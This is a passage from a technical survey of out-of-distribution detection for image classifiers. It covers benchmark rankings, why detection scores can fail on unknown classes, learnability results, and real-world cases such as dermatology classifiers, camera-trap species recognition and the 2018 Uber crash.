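The photographs come from the same source as the known images, so a detector has few differences in style to use. That can't be the main reason, though, because ImageNet-OOD's images went through much the same collection process and EVA-02 accepted only 18.8% of them.

How the images were selected probably matters more. Each one had to have fooled ImageNet's original annotators into thinking it showed a particular known class, whereas ImageNet-O's images were selected because they fooled a network. As with ImageNet-O, the FPR95 therefore doesn't estimate how often a detector would fail on ordinary photographs.

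Unknown images that aren't close relatives of a known class are also hard to detect. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that compare images with text, using only the names of the known classes. On average, these models accepted 83.1% of the close relatives, such as a tayra, and 75.6% of the other images, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool".

Labelling errors in the training images may also contribute, as with the oncillas labelled "tiger cat". ImageNet's makers collected the training set in the same way as the validation set, so it probably contains other tayras labelled "weasel". Rozumnyi and colleagues did not check this, but someone could by searching the training images for the 522 classes and retraining a classifier without the matches.

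### Which rankings carry over to other test sets

The best and worst of the eight classifiers are mostly the same across test sets. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared them on Fi-ImageNet-1K and 13 other sets. ResNet-50 had the worst FPR95 on all 14, and EVA-02 had the best on nine. The rankings in between vary more. For example, DINOv3 came third on NINCO, sixth on ImageNet-OOD and seventh on SSB-hard.

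Detection scores are harder to rank. Even with the classifier fixed as EVA-02, seven scores had the lowest FPR95 on at least one of the 14 sets. Mahalanobis++ did so most often, on six. This variation comes mainly from what the test sets contain rather than from small samples. When Rozumnyi and colleagues drew random samples of 655 images from the larger sets, the order of the 21 scores was nearly the same as on the full set, with rank correlations of at least 0.95.

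The choice of measure also changes the order. The table averages the results for six scores over the eight classifiers on Fi-ImageNet-1K.

| Score | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 70.3 | 79.6 |
| Energy | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| ViM | 77.0 | 77.6 |
| MSP | 78.4 | 74.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.7 | 75.4 |
| ASH | 92.2 | 59.6 |

Energy is five points better than the MSP on FPR95 but slightly worse on AUROC. Relative Mahalanobis++ is the best of the six on both measures.

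A detector's rank on small images does not reliably predict its rank on ImageNet. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the nearest-neighbour score had the highest near-OOD AUROC of any post-hoc score, at 90.6%, while ASH had 75.3%. With ImageNet-1K as the known classes, ASH was the best and the nearest-neighbour score was seven points lower.

Transformers clearly beat ResNet-50 in the 2026 results, but not in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. Pretraining probably explains the difference, since Zhang and colleagues used transformers trained only on ImageNet-1K.

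The ranking of two detectors can reverse even between versions of the same network. ReAct did slightly better than the MSP on the near sets with Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-50, which was 76.2% accurate. With Bitterwolf and colleagues' ResNet-50, which was 80.4% accurate, ReAct wrongly accepted an average of 97.4% of NINCO's images, compared with 72.4% for the MSP. This fits Krumpl and colleagues' finding that newer training methods can make some scores fail. A developer who retrains a classifier to make it more accurate would therefore have to test the detector again.

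## Whether known classes alone can teach a model to recognise unknown ones

In the 2026 tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, ResNet-50 was the worst of the eight classifiers and the only one trained on ImageNet-1K alone. Li and colleagues argue that this kind of weakness has no easy fix. A classifier trained only on known classes learns what separates them from each other, but its training doesn't require it to learn what separates them from everything else.

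### What detection scores measure

Scores computed from logits or probabilities measure how clearly one known label fits better than the others. Scores computed from feature vectors measure how unusual an image's features are compared with those of the training images. Li and colleagues point out that neither measures whether the image's class is new. A detector works when its score happens to match whether the class is new, and the experiments are designed to find cases where it doesn't.

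In the simplest experiment, a ResNet-18 learned three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and labelled about 95% of its test images correctly. Dogs were the unknown class. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, and its feature vectors for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs gave an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. In a similar test, a small network that had learned only cars and trucks was as confident about dogs as about trucks.

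Three classes is an extreme case. A network with 1,000 labels, 120 of them dog breeds, has to learn much finer features. Dietterich and Guyer also found that training on extra classes improves detection. The dog experiment shows that detection can fail completely, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in networks with many labels.

Li and colleagues also tested 14 larger networks with ImageNet-1K as the known classes. Detection using the maximum softmax probability (MSP) accepted 66.5% of the unknown images as known, averaged over ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. Part of the difficulty is that some known images fit several labels and therefore get low confidence. When the test used only known images that annotators had given several labels, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%.

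Another example from Li and colleagues, the "striped" category of Textures, is weaker because its pictures often show zebras, a known class. Scores based on logits did no better than chance on this category. Li and colleagues treat that result as confident error, but some of the confidence was justified.

### Whether the features contain the information

A feature-based detector can fail because the features lack the necessary information or because its score uses that information badly. To tell these causes apart, Li and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to feature vectors of known and unknown images, then tested it on other images from the same sets. They call it an oracle, because a real detector has no access to the unknown images. With four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, even the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD.

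They describe the remaining error as irreducible for any method that uses these features. This claim is too strong, since a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary and a more flexible one might do better. The improvement may be small, though. In a comparable test by Lee and Kang, replacing a linear detector with a small neural network raised the average AUROC by only 0.2 points.

Even when the features contain the information, a detector has to use the right directions in the feature space. Li and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance from only the 32 to 256 directions in which known and unknown images together varied most. AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average, but the useful directions depended on the test set. With a small vision transformer, the 32 directions that improved detection of ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis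 distance and ViM, which choose directions from known images alone, brought little or no improvement on the transformers.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap across 19 settings and seven datasets, including scanned documents and newsgroup posts. A linear classifier given labelled examples of the unknown classes reached an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector fitted on known data alone closed the gap. Those detectors still scored between 82% and 94% on four types of document that the network had never seen, but only 51% to 60% on a newsgroup about Mac hardware, where the classifier with labels scored 88%.

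An earlier version of the document test mistakenly counted memos as an unknown class, although the network had trained on them. The oracle, a classifier given labelled examples, separated the memos perfectly. A Mahalanobis detector using the same measurements had an AUROC of 32.6%, because it correctly scored the memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from training, the detector's AUROC was 91.1%. An oracle can pick out any recognisable group of images, whether or not the group is new, so its score can overstate how well the features distinguish new classes from known ones.

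### Recognising a dataset instead of a new class

Lee and Kang measured this effect with five sets of unknown images. They split each set in half, fitted a detector on one half and tested it on the other. They then repeated the test with a detector fitted only on the other four sets, so it had seen no images from the set it was tested on.

Across 11 ImageNet classifiers, the change lowered a linear detector's average AUROC from 98.9% to 91.7% and raised its FPR95 from 5.0% to 35.3%. A developer relying on the first test would expect the detector to accept one unknown image in 20, but it would accept more than one in three from a new source. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, FPR95 rose from 26.2% to 79.8%.

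*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) states that detectors trained on labelled unknown data tend to do better than other detectors, but need complete and relevant training data. The results above suggest that images from several other collections of unknown classes may not be relevant enough.

A detector can recognise a dataset by the known classes that its images resemble. If many images in one set look a little like daisies, a detector trained on half of it can learn to treat closeness to the daisy class as a sign of an unknown image. This works on the other half of the set but not on a set of musical instruments. To test this, Lee and Kang fitted linear detectors to an image's distances from all 1,000 class means, together with the length of its feature vector after rescaling. One detector received the distances in a fixed class order,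 and the other received them sorted by size, which keeps every number but hides which class it belongs to.

| Order of the distances | Fitted on the same set, AUROC (%) | Fitted on the other four sets, AUROC (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By class | 98.4 | 90.1 | 8.3 |
| By size | 92.1 | 88.9 | 3.1 |

Hiding the classes removed more than half of the inflation. Knowing the classes still helped by 1.2 points on a new set of images, but on CIFAR-100 it lowered AUROC on a new set from 80.0% to 76.1%.

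Lee and Kang also derived a formula for the inflation of a linear detector. Let Δ be the difference between the average features of one unknown set and those of the known images, scaled by how much the features vary. Let θ be the angle between Δ and the corresponding difference for the other unknown sets combined. Moving from the first kind of test to the second reduces the separation between known and unknown scores, in standard deviations, by

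$$\lVert\Delta\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

If Δ has a length of 3, a detector fitted on the same set has an AUROC of 98.3%. A cosine of 0.9 reduces the separation to 2.7 and the AUROC to 97.2%, while a cosine of 0.4 reduces them to 1.2 and 80.2%. In the experiments, the average cosine was 0.91 for detectors that could not identify classes and 0.42 for those that could.

Choosing one constant on a separate validation set caused no such inflation. Lee and Kang tuned one weight in a Mahalanobis-type score on the dataset OpenOOD designates for this purpose, and the two kinds of test differed by only 0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. Choosing the weight on the test dataset inflated AUROC by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. The common practice of tuning one constant on validation images therefore seems sound, though it gained little here. On ImageNet, the tuned score had an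 AUROC of 89.4%, compared with 89.1% for VarRatio, which has no constant.

More varied examples also help. The detector that knew the classes reached an AUROC of 84.8% on a new ImageNet test set after fitting on one other set and 90.1% after fitting on four, and its AUROC was still rising. An extra "unknown" label fails in the same way when there are too few examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. It rejected bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

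### Ensembles and larger networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Their disagreement about an image can serve as a detection score, because it reflects uncertainty about which network is right. Bayesian methods do something similar by averaging over many plausible settings of a network's weights.

Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as the model trains on more images of known classes, although unknown classes don't become any rarer. They tested this with a Bayesian last layer that used features from a ResNet-18 to classify images as aeroplanes, dogs or trucks. With more training images, detection got worse and approached the performance of a single ordinary network.

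The objection is less convincing for ensembles of whole networks. The experiment varied only the last layer, so every version used the same features. Networks trained separately can learn different features, and their predictions on unknown classes can differ even with unlimited training images of known classes. They may still make many of the same mistakes, as the transfer of ImageNet-O images between architectures suggests.

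Larger networks with wider training do better, but they improve slowly on hard cases. The largest of the 12 networks compared was a version of DINOv2, which learned from a very large set of internet images. With this network, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still more than 5 points below 100%, and the best of six ordinary scores did worse than the oracle. A detector that has to work on new sources probably can't close all of the gap between that score and the oracle, because the oracle can use features specific to ImageNet-OOD. Scale and wider training nevertheless helped MaxLogit considerably. It accepted 80.4% of ImageNet-OOD images with a ResNet-50 and 44.8% with the large DINOv2.

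Higher accuracy on known classes does not reliably substitute for wider training. Across 54 networks, Li and colleagues found that the MSP's AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy at first, then varied much more above an accuracy of about 75%. In the ResNet-50 comparison by Krumpl and colleagues, accuracy stopped being a useful guide at a similar level.

### Generative density models

A generative model can learn which images are common among the known classes, without using labels. For an image x, it estimates the density p(x | known), and a detector could reject images with a low density. This seems to address novelty directly, but by Bayes' rule the odds that an image is unknown are

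$$\frac{P(\text{unknown}\mid x)}{P(\text{known}\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid\text{unknown})}{p(x\mid\text{known})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{unknown})}{P(\text{known})}$$

The generative model supplies only p(x | known). The odds also depend on what unknown images look like and how often they occur.

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with data in which each point is a single number. Known data follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unknown data follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An accurate model of the known data ranks points as more likely to be unknown the farther they are from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A very inaccurate model, centred far to the left of 0, ranks points as more likely to be unknown the farther right they lie, which gives 92.1%.

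The inaccurate model detects the unknown data better only because they happen to lie on the right. If the unknown data were centred on −2, its AUROC would be 7.9%, while the accurate model's would still be 85.5%. Choosing the best detector therefore requires information about the unknown data, and without it the example gives no reason to prefer an inaccurate model.

Experiments with images show the same weak link between modelling known images well and detecting unknown ones. The Mahalanobis distance corresponds to a Gaussian model of each known class. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's features with one that treats all directions alike, the Gaussian model described known images less well but detected ImageNet-OOD images better. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet-1K detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on Textures,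 whose images it could often reconstruct accurately from noisy copies although it had never trained on them.

Density also depends on which differences between images the model takes into account. Suppose the known data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat, with as many dogs as cats. Each dog breed is then about 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that distinguishes breeds will assign an ordinary dog a much lower density than an ordinary cat. This difference doesn't help a developer who wants to reject anything that isn't a pet.

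Some detectors use typicality instead, checking whether an image has properties that most known images share. But someone still has to choose the properties, and the result depends on that choice. For example, almost every point drawn from a Gaussian with many dimensions lies far from the centre. A point exactly at the centre is therefore unusual if the detector checks distance from the centre, but ordinary if it checks the average of the coordinates.

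### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied what any algorithm could achieve with known images alone. They considered a family of situations, each pairing a distribution of known images with a distribution of unknown ones. Detection is learnable for the family if one algorithm, given enough known images, gets as close as desired to the lowest error its available rules allow in every situation. This must hold whatever share of the images it meets in use is unknown.

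Three of their results cover the main cases:

- **Overlap:** Detection isn't learnable if the same images can come from known and unknown classes. This assumes that the available rules include ones that make no errors on known images and ones that make none on unknown images.
- **No overlap:** If the family includes every situation without overlap, detection still isn't learnable with rules of limited flexibility (finite VC dimension). This assumes that some rule can reject any given image and that there is no limit on how many images a rule can accept. For fully connected networks of sufficient size, detection is learnable in this family only if the number of possible inputs is finite.
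- **A finite number of known distributions:** If the inputs are also bounded, detection is learnable exactly when one rule can come as close as desired to the lowest error on the known images and on every permitted set of unknown images at once.

Suppose known and unknown images overlap, so that 10% of the known ones are indistinguishable from 10% of the unknown ones, and the rest are easy to tell apart. If 90% of the images in use are unknown, accepting the ambiguous ones as known gives an overall error of 9%, while rejecting them gives 1%. If only 10% are unknown, the two error rates swap. An algorithm trained only on known images has no information about which case applies, so no amount of training data lets it reach 1% in both.

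Digital photographs satisfy the condition that the number of inputs is finite, but the number of possible photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each colour value, has more than 362,000 digits. Learnability in this sense does not establish whether a practical number of training images is enough.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the paper, proves similar limits for AUROC, so the difficulty doesn't come only from choosing a threshold.

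Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give more positive results. If every unknown image lies more than a fixed distance from every known one, a detector can accept any image within that distance of a training image and reject the rest. It never accepts an unknown image, and it wrongly rejects fewer known ones as the training set grows. A lack of overlap between known and unknown images isn't enough by itself to make detection learnable, but they prove that it is enough when one of the two groups also has a sufficiently smooth density.

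They name ImageNet and ImageNet-O as a benchmark with this kind of separation, but they don't measure it. ImageNet-O is a doubtful example, since about a fifth of its images show known objects. A gap would also give little assurance if covering the known region took too many training images. Covering a square with cells a tenth of its width takes 100 cells, and covering a cube takes 1,000. With the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, the number would be 1 followed by 2,048 zeros. Real feature vectors vary in far fewer directions, so the number needed is much smaller, but nobody has shown that ImageNet's 1.28 million training images are enough.

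Fang and colleagues suggest that some near-distribution tasks involve overlap between known and unknown classes and may not be learnable, but they leave the general case open. Classes can look alike without overlapping. For example, a clear photograph of a viceroy shows the line that distinguishes it from a monarch. Photographs of the horned viper and the sidewinder come closer to overlapping.

### How far good results answer the argument

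Post-hoc scores can work well with better features. In Lee and Kang's experiments, VarRatio with ConvNeXtV2 had an average AUROC of 94.6% over five test sets, with nothing fitted to unknown images. EVA-02 also rejected most ImageNet-OOD images in the 2026 tests. Li and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the whole approach fundamentally flawed. A score that measures familiarity can detect new classes well when the network represents them differently from known ones.

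But both networks had also trained on ImageNet-21K, so their results don't show that known classes alone are enough. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes helps, particularly if those include the unknown ones. In their comparison, networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD's images, were much better at detecting those images.

An imperfect detector can also be useful. Garov and Chaudhuri argue that existing detectors work reasonably well in practice, perhaps because real data are easier than the worst cases in the theorems. Averaged over Lee and Kang's 11 ImageNet classifiers, VarRatio rejected about 40% of near-distribution images and 71% of far ones while rejecting 5% of known images. Even with an ordinary ResNet-50, it had an AUROC of 88.2%, so training on known classes does teach a network something about unknown ones.

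Despite both replies, a network could still give a new class the same features as a known one, and testing it on images of known classes won't reveal the problem. The network that could hardly tell dogs from its known classes had correctly labelled 95% of the test images from those known classes.

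## What missed unknown classes cost in real use

The harm from labelling an unknown class as a known one depends on what people or machines do with the label. A detection score can reduce that harm only if the system responds usefully when the score is low.

### Responses to a low score

A system can respond to a score below the threshold in several ways:

- It can abstain, which means giving no label. This suits an app whose user can look for the answer elsewhere.
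- It can ask a person. This takes time, and the person sees only the flagged images. If a detector flags 82 of 100 unknown images and the reviewer recognises 90% of those, the two together still miss 26.
- It can give a broader label, such as "mammal", if its classes form a hierarchy.
- It can move to a safe state. Arizona's rules for driverless test vehicles call this a minimal risk condition and give a complete stop as an example, as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

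### How many alarms are right

Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 images, of which 9,900 show known classes and 100 show unknown ones. A threshold that accepts 95% of the known images rejects the other 5%, or 495 images, by mistake. The table shows the result for three values of FPR95. EVA-02 had an FPR95 of 18% on ImageNet-O, and the best detectors had about 65% on Fi-ImageNet-1K.

| FPR95 (%) | Unknown images caught | Unknown images missed | Total alarms | Alarms that are right (%) |
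|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 595 | 17 |
| 18 | 82 | 18 | 577 | 14 |
| 65 | 35 | 65 | 530 | 7 |

Even if a detector caught every unknown image, five out of six of its alarms would be false, because the threshold would still flag 495 images of known classes.

If π is the share of images that are unknown, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of known images it rejects, the share of alarms that are right is

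$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

If a detector flags 82% of images of unknown classes and wrongly flags 5% of images of known classes, the share of flagged images that are actually of unknown classes depends on how common those images are. It is 65% if one image in ten is of an unknown class, 14% if one in 100 is, and 1.6% if one in 1,000 is.

AUROC doesn't depend on π, so a high AUROC can go with a poor alarm. EVA-02's AUROC on ImageNet-O was 95.8%. If the scores of known and unknown images followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would give these results on the 10,000 images:

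| Known images rejected (%) | False alarms | Unknown images caught | Alarms that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 495 | 79 | 14 |
| 1 | 99 | 55 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 26 | 72 |

All three rows describe the same detector. A developer can use it to get mostly correct alarms or to catch most unknown images, but not both.

Benchmarks can't supply π, because their makers choose how many unknown images to include. Benchmarks of deliberately hard images don't supply r either.

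A developer could estimate π by labelling a random sample of the images users send. If the true rate is 1%, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten unknown images, which would put the rate between 0.4% and 1.6%. Ten images are too few to measure r well, since a catch rate of 82% would have a standard error of 12 points. π can also change after the system goes into use.

### Skin conditions missing from the training list

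Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) studied this problem at Google in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, using 14,427 skin cases from California and Hawaii, each with up to six photographs. The 26 conditions with at least 100 cases were the known classes. Another 199 conditions were each too rare to learn, but together they made up about 22% of the cases.

The researchers split the rare conditions into training, validation and test groups, so the classifier could learn from 68 rare conditions as outliers but had never trained on the 65 in the test group.

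| Method | AUROC (%) | False positive rate at 95% true positives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 68.1 | 90.4 |
| MSP | 72.1 | 81.3 |
| Outlier exposure | 72.9 | 81.0 |
| One extra label for all outliers | 75.6 | 72.3 |
| Hierarchical outlier detection | 79.4 | 65.9 |
| Best ensemble of five networks | 83.0 | 61.4 |

Hierarchical outlier detection, the researchers' own method, gives each rare training condition its own label and sums those labels' probabilities to detect unknown conditions. Training with less varied outliers, 17 rare conditions instead of 68, lowered the method's AUROC to 73.1%, barely better than the MSP's.

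The paper does not specify which group counts as positive in the last column. If it is the known conditions, the best ensemble accepted 61.4% of the cases with unseen conditions. Among 10,000 cases, 2,000 of them with unseen conditions, it would flag 772 of those 2,000 and raise 400 false alarms. About two-thirds of its alarms would be correct, far more than in the 1% example, but it would still assign 1,228 patients a condition they didn't have.

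Roy and colleagues also assigned costs to the possible mistakes. A wrong label costs 1, whether or not the condition is known. Abstaining costs 0.5 if the condition is known and nothing if it is unknown. Let q be the probability that a case is unknown, and e the probability that the label is wrong if the case is known. Answering then costs q + (1 − q)e on average, and abstaining costs 0.5(1 − q), so abstaining is cheaper when

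$$\frac{q}{1-q} > 0.5 - e$$

The best ensemble labelled 76.3% of known cases correctly, so its error rate on them, e, is about 0.24. At that error rate, the system should abstain once q, the probability that the condition is unknown, exceeds about 21%, even though a known condition is still much more likely at that point.

The ensemble's total cost was lowest at a threshold that caught 92% of the unseen conditions. But 44% of the test cases had unseen conditions, twice the share in the full collection, and the best threshold depends on that share. The table compares two extreme policies under the same costs.

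| Share of unseen conditions (%) | Average cost of always answering | Average cost of always abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 44 (test set) | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| 22 (full collection) | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

A clinic that copied the threshold from the test would probably abstain too often. The penalties for errors are also rough, as Roy and colleagues acknowledge. For example, they give a missed melanoma and a missed harmless rash the same penalty if neither condition is on the list.

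The researchers designed this study's test so that its failures would be due to unknown classes. The test used stored cases, so it measures errors but not harm to patients.

### New species in a national park

Ecologists use motion-activated cameras, called camera traps, to monitor wildlife. *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents a system for classifying camera-trap images from Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique. The system keeps the classifier's confident labels, sends the remaining images to people, and then retrains the classifier on both.

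They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to give unfamiliar images a low energy score, using 14 categories as outliers. On other images from those categories, the energy score flagged 90.1%, while softmax confidence flagged 59.3%. This comparison favours the energy score because the network had already trained on those categories. The energy score flagged 75.7% of images from 15 categories that were completely new to the network, which is a fairer figure. Its threshold was also much stricter than usual, flagging about a fifth of the known images instead of 5%.

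The team then ran the system on 623,333 new photographs, and it flagged 21.3% of them, or about 133,000. Two species had appeared in the park since the training data were collected. Leopards had returned naturally, and conservationists had reintroduced African wild dogs. The system flagged 4 of the 5 leopard images and 20 of the 24 wild dog images.

Only about one flagged photograph in 5,500 therefore showed either species. This is an extremely poor rate for detecting new species, but the flagging was still useful. Miao and colleagues estimate that one expert needs about 200 working days to label a million images. At that rate, the flagged images would take 27 days and the full set 125. Many of the other flagged images were also worth checking, because they showed known animals that were dark, distorted or partly out of the picture.

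The system missed five photographs of leopards and wild dogs because of unknown classes, but its accepted labels contained many more errors. Two experts checked 1,000 of these labels and agreed with 88.6%, which implies about 56,000 wrong labels among the accepted photographs. The number of errors is a poor measure of the harm they do, however, because new arrivals are often the animals that conservationists most want to find. The confident mistakes that Miao and colleagues show involve obscured animals, which is a problem of unusual views.

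### Species classifiers in use in 2025 and 2026

A camera-trap system can find an animal without knowing its species. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019) describes a general animal detector that does this, followed by a separate classifier for each project. SpeciesNet, Google's classifier for about 2,000 species, now works similarly. But *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) and *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) point out that SpeciesNet and two other well-known classifiers can't recognise species outside their training data.

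SpeciesNet can give a broader label than a species when its confidence is low. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, tested it on 31,131 photographs from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. It named a species in 57% of them and was right in 93.6% of those cases. In another 31.7% it gave a correct but broader label, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. Fergus argues that broader labels suit wildlife surveys but not alerts, since a ranger who has asked for alerts about buffalo won't get one for "bovidae family".

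A regional classifier for 33 African species and groups was 90.1% accurate, against 53.0% for SpeciesNet. The comparison mainly measures covariate shift, because nearly 90% of the photographs showed listed species at new sites. The rest had labels such as "Cape porcupine", a species missing from the regional classifier's list. For these, Fergus counted the name of a listed relative as correct, and the classifier gave such a name about nine times out of ten. Such an answer is a missed unknown class by the usual definition, though it would matter little to someone who only wants to know whether the animal is a porcupine.

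Testing classifiers with a short list of species can also make them look better than they would be in the field. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026), every model did worse with a list of 1,096 classes than with each camera's own species list.

Five organisations in Britain and Kenya use the alert software that Fergus describes. At one Kenyan site, an elephant alert automatically opens a valve on a well's water supply, so a wrong label could have a physical effect before anyone checks it. Fergus reports no measurements from these deployments, so it is not known how often the software mislabels unlisted species.

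### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed how the system had classified her before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
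| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and other | stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The system labelled unknown objects "other", so it had a way to respond to something it didn't recognise, but the response was unsafe. It treated these objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the label changed. Those positions would have shown that something was moving across the road, even if the system couldn't identify it.

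When the system detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system also wasn't designed to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a collision. The car was still travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it hit her.

Uber's system had a "pedestrian" label, so its failure to recognise the woman was not due to an unknown class. The NTSB attributes that failure to a design that didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It says the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and lists Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

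Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and removed the one-second delay. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, compared with 45 before the crash, so the result may not hold at higher speeds.

### The argument from AI safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues, argues that recognising one's own ignorance is a key skill in unfamiliar situations. Machine learning systems often lack this skill. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings makes many mistakes on noisy ones, often with high confidence. The paper also imagines a cleaning robot that does harm in an office by using harsh chemicals that had worked well on factory floors.

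Hendrycks, who led the work on ImageNet-O, wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) with colleagues. The paper treats anomaly detection as a way to trigger fail-safes when something unexpected happens, and as one of several layers of protection. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches specific causes of distribution shift with specific safety problems, and argues that methods developed for one can often help with the other.

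Layers help most when they fail on different inputs. A post-hoc detector is a weak second layer in this respect, because it relies on the same network as the classifier. A human reviewer is more independent but can fail in other ways. The NTSB describes the Uber operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

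The crash also shows the value of an independent safety layer. The car, a Volvo, came with its own radar and emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming the car's sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.
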